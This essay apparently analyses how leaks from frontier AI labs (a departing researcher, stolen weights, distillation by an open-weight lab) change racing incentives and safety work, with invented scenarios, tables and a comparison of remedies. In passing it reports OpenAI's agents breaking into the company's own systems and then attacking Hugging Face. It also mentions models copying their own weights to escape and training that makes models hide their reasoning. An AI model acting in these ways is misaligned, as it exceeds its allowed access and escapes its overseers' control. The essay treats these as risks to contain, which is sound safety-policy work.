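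Staff also need managers who listen. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a more compartmentalised company, those employees might not have known enough to give a warning.

Secrecy also makes outside review harder. Every auditor with deep access is another possible source of leaks, and the Mythos intrusion shows that the risk from outsiders is real. But a lab that shuts evaluators out for this reason also escapes criticism, so an outsider can't easily tell caution from self-protection. METR's assessment of Anthropic, with its redacted evidence, was one attempt at a compromise. The government's framework has a similar problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that Nolan quotes, objected that a rulebook can't protect the public "if only tech companies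 know what's in the rulebook".

Labs are likely to publish less research at the higher security levels, because they would have to prevent leaks through conference talks and informal discussions. If a lab applies the same limits to its safety researchers, rivals lose safety methods that the lab would have wanted them to use. Tight controls can also slow safety research inside the lab, because people who study a model's internal workings often need direct access to its weights, which strong security restricts.

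Defenders of secrecy can reply that a lab doesn't have to protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a lab might guard its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2. Strict controls suit weights best, because hiding them from most of the staff doesn't stop anyone from discussing a danger. A lab could also keep a training method secret while publishing what the resulting model can do and how it failed its tests. IFP's proposals fit this approach, since they combine stronger protection for weights with public information about risks and legal protection for whistleblowers.

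The reply works less well when the risk comes from the technique itself. For example, if a new training method makes models hide their reasoning, a lab can't fully explain the danger without revealing something about the method. A confidential report to an evaluator or a government agency would be better than publishing the finding or staying silent.

### When security counts as safety effort

Security spending counts as safety effort when it makes a model less dangerous to people outside the lab. That depends on the danger.

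| Danger | Does security spending reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Criminals or a hostile state run stolen weights | Yes, until they can get an equally capable model elsewhere |
| A model escapes or copies its own weights to another computer | Yes, if the controls apply to the lab's AI agents as well as to people |
| An intruder or employee secretly alters a model | Yes, if the controls cover changes as well as copying |
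| Customers misuse a model through the lab's own product | Hardly: this needs safeguards in the product |
| The lab releases a model that pursues harmful goals | No: this needs alignment research and testing |
| A smaller lead pushes the lab to shorten its tests | Only if the lab would use the lead it protects for testing |

The second row has become more important since July. OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems before they attacked Hugging Face, so limits on access and outgoing data now have to work against a lab's own models too. Limits that a lab pays for out of fear of spies may therefore also help contain its AI.

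Protecting a training technique is harder to classify. A rival that steals one doesn't immediately have a dangerous model, so most of the safety benefit comes from preserving the lab's lead. If a lab moves 20 engineers from alignment research to guarding its techniques, it lengthens its lead but makes its own models somewhat more likely to cause an accident. The move improves safety overall only if the lab uses enough of the extra time for safety work to make up for the research it gave up.

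## Three leaks judged from start to finish

The three invented leaks below all happen at the same lab, so any differences in the results come from the leaks themselves. Lab A has the best model. Lab B is a domestic competitor with as many chips as A and equally good staff. An open-weight lab and a foreign lab are further behind, and the foreign lab has a tenth of A's computing power. The leads are close to the estimates for real labs in 2026, but the levels of hostility between the labs are guesses.

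| Rival | Months behind A | Enmity | Safety work A can do without being overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B | 3 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| Open-weight lab | 6 | 0.5 | 10 months (total safety) |
| Foreign lab | 8 | 0.8 | 10 months (total safety) |

The last column uses the gap and enmity rule and assumes that total safety takes ten months of work. Up to that maximum, the months A can put into safety equal its lead divided by the rival's enmity. A has to stay ahead of every rival, so it can do only the smallest number of months in the column, which is six. Real labs may do much less. In Amodei's example, a country with a two-year lead uses a quarter of it for safety. A lab that did the same with a three-month lead would use about three weeks.

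The reward for speed starts at Gan's racing hurdle of 8.3% a month. A lower hurdle means that labs will accept more delay.

### A researcher takes a technique to an equally strong rival

A senior researcher leaves A for B and brings a training technique that doubles efficiency. B would have found it in six months anyway. At the frontier's pace since April 2024, the technique is worth about two months to B. B has the chips to use it and the researcher supplies the tacit knowledge, so the usable share is high. It may still be below 100%, because a technique that works in one lab's training runs may not work as well in another's. A also loses some time replacing the researcher.

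| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the technique to B | 1 month | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| Usable share | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Time B saves | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Time A loses | None | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| A's remaining lead | 2.5 months | 1 month | None |
| Safety work lost, by the rule | 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |
| Safety work lost if A spends a quarter of its lead | 4 days | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

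People who follow the labs closely disagree about how much such a technique is worth. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post from an AI safety group, ranks algorithms and architecture as historically the least important kind of insider knowledge. An older essay, Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, predicted that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, even a tenfold advantage is worth over eight months. But if A had a secret worth eight months and led B by only three, B would need secrets of its own worth five. That could happen after a rare breakthrough, but it is unlikely to be typical of two closely matched labs.

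Statistical evidence also suggests that leaked techniques have modest value. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. Company-specific techniques mattered more for smaller models. The data end in March 2025 and the main results use a single benchmark, so the study may understate what newer training methods contribute.

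The reward for speed hardly changes, because A's researchers could already leave whenever they liked. If a series of departures convinced labs that they would lose a tenth of every lead this way, the hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 7.5%. A would probably respond with low-effort measures, such as better exit procedures and sharing techniques only with the teams that need them. Controls that slow research would hurt such a closely matched lab more than they helped it.

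The leak therefore makes A somewhat less careful. The verdict would reverse if B had already been ahead, which is possible because public scores for the leading American labs overlap so much. If B led by one month, the same two-month shift would extend its lead to three months, and the time it could spend on safety work would rise from two months to six.

### A foreign lab steals a model's weights

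The foreign lab copies the weights of A's best model, which A finished two months ago. It can use almost everything the model can do, but with a tenth of A's computing power, it can run only about a tenth as many copies. Weights can also reveal some of the methods behind a model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

A's lead in available capability immediately falls from eight months to two. A would lose three months of its lead if the stolen model were five months old, and all eight if it were brand new.

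Much of this loss is temporary. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models followers whose research capacity grows with the square root of their computing power. In this model, a lab with a tenth of A's computing power has about 32% of A's research capacity, or as much as A had 20 months ago. Without any more stolen or copied knowledge, the foreign lab would fall back to eight months behind in about ten months. If copying had instead been holding the gap at eight months, and continues in proportion to the gap, half of the six months the lab gained would still disappear in about eight months.

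| Age of the stolen model | A's lead just after the theft | Safety work lost, by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5 months over the foreign lab, 3 over B | None |
| 2 months | 2 months over the foreign lab | 3.5 months |
| New | None | 6 months |

The rule probably exaggerates these losses because it treats the foreign lab as able to build the next model as easily as it runs this one. If A knows how few chips the thief has, it may still worry mainly about B. If A spends a quarter of its lead over the nearest rival on safety, it loses about a week of safety work when that lead falls from three months to two.

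The theft also doesn't make racing less rewarding. B learns nothing from it, so A and B have as much to gain from beating each other as before, and the hurdle stays at 8.3%.

A's security response depends on whether it notices the leak. In the earlier example, controls took 0.6 months of research time a year and lowered the chance of theft by ten percentage points. If A would lose six months to a theft, those controls just break even. If A now thinks the same controls would lower the chance by 20 points, it expects them to save twice as much time as they take, and it has good reason to adopt them.

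This is the most harmful of the three leaks. It shortens the lead without reducing the reward for speed, and it gives a powerful model to people who can remove its safeguards. However, the theft might lower the risk if the foreign lab had been about to deploy a cruder model of its own, used A's better-tested model instead, and left A's safety training intact.

### An open-weight lab copies a model and releases the result

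The open-weight lab collects many answers from A's model, trains on them and publishes the new weights. US agencies say six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

How much a student learns depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on worked answers from three commercial models. Its score on school maths problems rose from under 1% to 52–55%, compared with 3% after training on plain questions and answers. On much harder problems it reached only 12–16%, compared with 11% after the plain training. A larger student would probably learn more, but the results suggest that copying transfers routine skill better than the ability to solve hard problems.

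Here the usable share is the part of the six-month gap that copying closes. The table's high figure is close to the industry estimate IFP reported.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| A's lead over the open-weight lab afterwards | 5.4 months | 4.5 months | 3 months |
| Safety work lost, by the rule | None | None | None |
| Racing hurdle if every new model gets copied | 7.9% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
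| How much sooner anyone can download the ability | 0.6 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |

A loses up to three months of its lead over the open-weight lab but none of its lead over B, and B is still the lab that limits A's safety work. But if the open-weight lab were more hostile, with an enmity of 0.8, A would lose about 11 days of safety work in the middle case and over two months in the high case.

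The fall in the hurdle assumes that the commercial prize shrinks by the same percentage as the time before a free copy appears. A single copied model wouldn't change the prize much. Labs might react to regular copying by releasing new models sooner to stay ahead of the free ones, which would cancel some of the benefit.

A would probably hide its model's reasoning, check customers more carefully and close suspicious accounts. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full text, but they still learned something. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for outside researchers to notice when a model is planning something harmful.

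The release barely affects how careful A is and might slow the race slightly, but it makes the ability available to everyone sooner. Pilz and colleagues stress that a developer can't take released weights back. How harmful the leak is therefore depends on what the copied model can do. If it is mainly better at writing and routine programming, the leak is harmless or mildly helpful. If it can break into computer systems, the lost 1.5 months matter a great deal, because defenders need that time to repair their software.

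### Common errors

It is easy to overestimate a leak's effect by measuring the secret's value to its owner instead of the time it saves the rival. Using an outdated rate of progress also inflates the estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a trend from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a leak that doubles a rival's efficiency would seem to save it eight months, but a rival that is also buying chips at the recent pace would make the same gain in two months without the leak.

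Johnson and colleagues found that stricter noncompete rules reduce patenting, which is a good reason to loosen them in most industries. In a dangerous race, though, more invention could mean that labs reach the danger sooner. Patents also don't measure how careful a lab is, since a lab could file a hundred of them while skipping its tests.

A third error is to assume that the leader will use its lead to improve safety. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, winners had on average made more unsafe moves than losers, because players got ahead by making unsafe moves. If a real lab leads for a similar reason, protecting its lead may help the least careful competitor.

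News of a lab's progress is also easy to confuse with the techniques behind it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 0.6 face an average disaster risk of 78% if each knows only its own capability, and 75% if both capabilities are public. In the same model, a leaked technique that halves a capability gap of 0.4 raises the risk from 50% to 75%. News can have larger effects in other models, but someone who hears that "A's breakthrough leaked" should find out whether B learned how to do it or only that A had done it.

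### Comparing remedies

Most proposed remedies protect a lead, which gives the leader more time for safety but also makes getting ahead more rewarding.

| Remedy | Effect on leads | Effect on the reward for speed | Effect on staff who want to leave over safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete or paid notice period | Delays what staff carry to rivals | Raises it slightly | Makes leaving more costly |
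| Trade secret suits | Deter people from copying files | Little | May frighten people who keep evidence |
| Tighter security | Protects mainly against theft | Raises it slightly | Small at low levels, severe at the highest |
| Limits on distillation | Lengthen leads over copiers, but not over B | Raise it | None |
| A common rule on pace | Keeps leads among the labs it binds, but shortens them over others | Lowers it sharply | Gives them less reason to leave |
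| Sharing safety methods | Little, unless the methods also improve capability | Little | Lets them continue their work elsewhere |

A six-month paid notice period would have prevented B's gain of 1.5 months from the researcher, since B would have found the technique by then. A would still lose half a month from the researcher's departure. The wait may harm researchers in ways their pay doesn't make up for. Axios reports that some expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work, and that top researchers care deeply about access to computing power. For someone with these concerns, even six months away from a lab is a heavy penalty for objecting to its safety practices. A fair rule could exempt people who join a university, a government agency or an independent evaluator, because none of these competes with the lab.

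Trade secret suits work best against copied files, so they would do little against a researcher who only remembers a technique. Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, describe recent disputes in which companies accuse employees of taking secrets in their last days on the job, hiding the transfer and going straight to a competitor. Suits over distillation are less certain to succeed. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, says courts haven't explicitly decided whether distillation violates the federal trade secret law. The same law lets employees disclose secrets in confidence to the government to report a suspected violation of law, but a dangerous model may not violate any law.

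Tighter security is the best remedy for the stolen weights. It needn't silence staff, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection in their second security level. But at the fourth level, the lab reviews what employees publish, restricts their foreign travel and makes them report relationships, and the fifth adds living quarters on site. Employees under those conditions would find it hard to raise an alarm outside the company or look for another job. That is a good reason to reserve the highest levels for weights and a few exceptionally dangerous techniques.

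Limits on distillation that push Chinese labs to do more of their own research could lengthen the American lead now but shorten the pause that lead could support later. Suppose a follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace with the leader, which then pauses. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower catches up in six months if it does all its own research, but needs 9.1 months if 61% of its progress comes from the leader's knowledge.

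A common rule on pace is the only remedy here that greatly reduces the reward for speed. In Gan's model, a rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Voluntary restraint by one lab is much weaker. If one of three labs cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the risk falls only to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one from binding all three. The rule still needs inspection, because a lab that cheats secretly improves its chance of winning. It also has to cover foreign labs eventually, or the pause can last only until they catch up.

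Sharing safety methods would help after any of the three leaks. The researcher's move left A with a one-month lead and time for two months of safety work, which gave it a safety level of 0.2. If shared methods halved the time needed for total safety, those two months would give A a level of 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries can also reduce enmity. If B's enmity also fell from 0.5 to 0.4, A's safety level would rise to 0.5, close to the 0.6 it could reach before the leak.

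*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a way for labs to share the cost of safety research. If a government required AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual insurer that they jointly owned, the insurer could fund safety research for all of them. Its incentive would be that fewer accidents mean fewer claims. However, it might neglect disasters too large for any insurer to cover.
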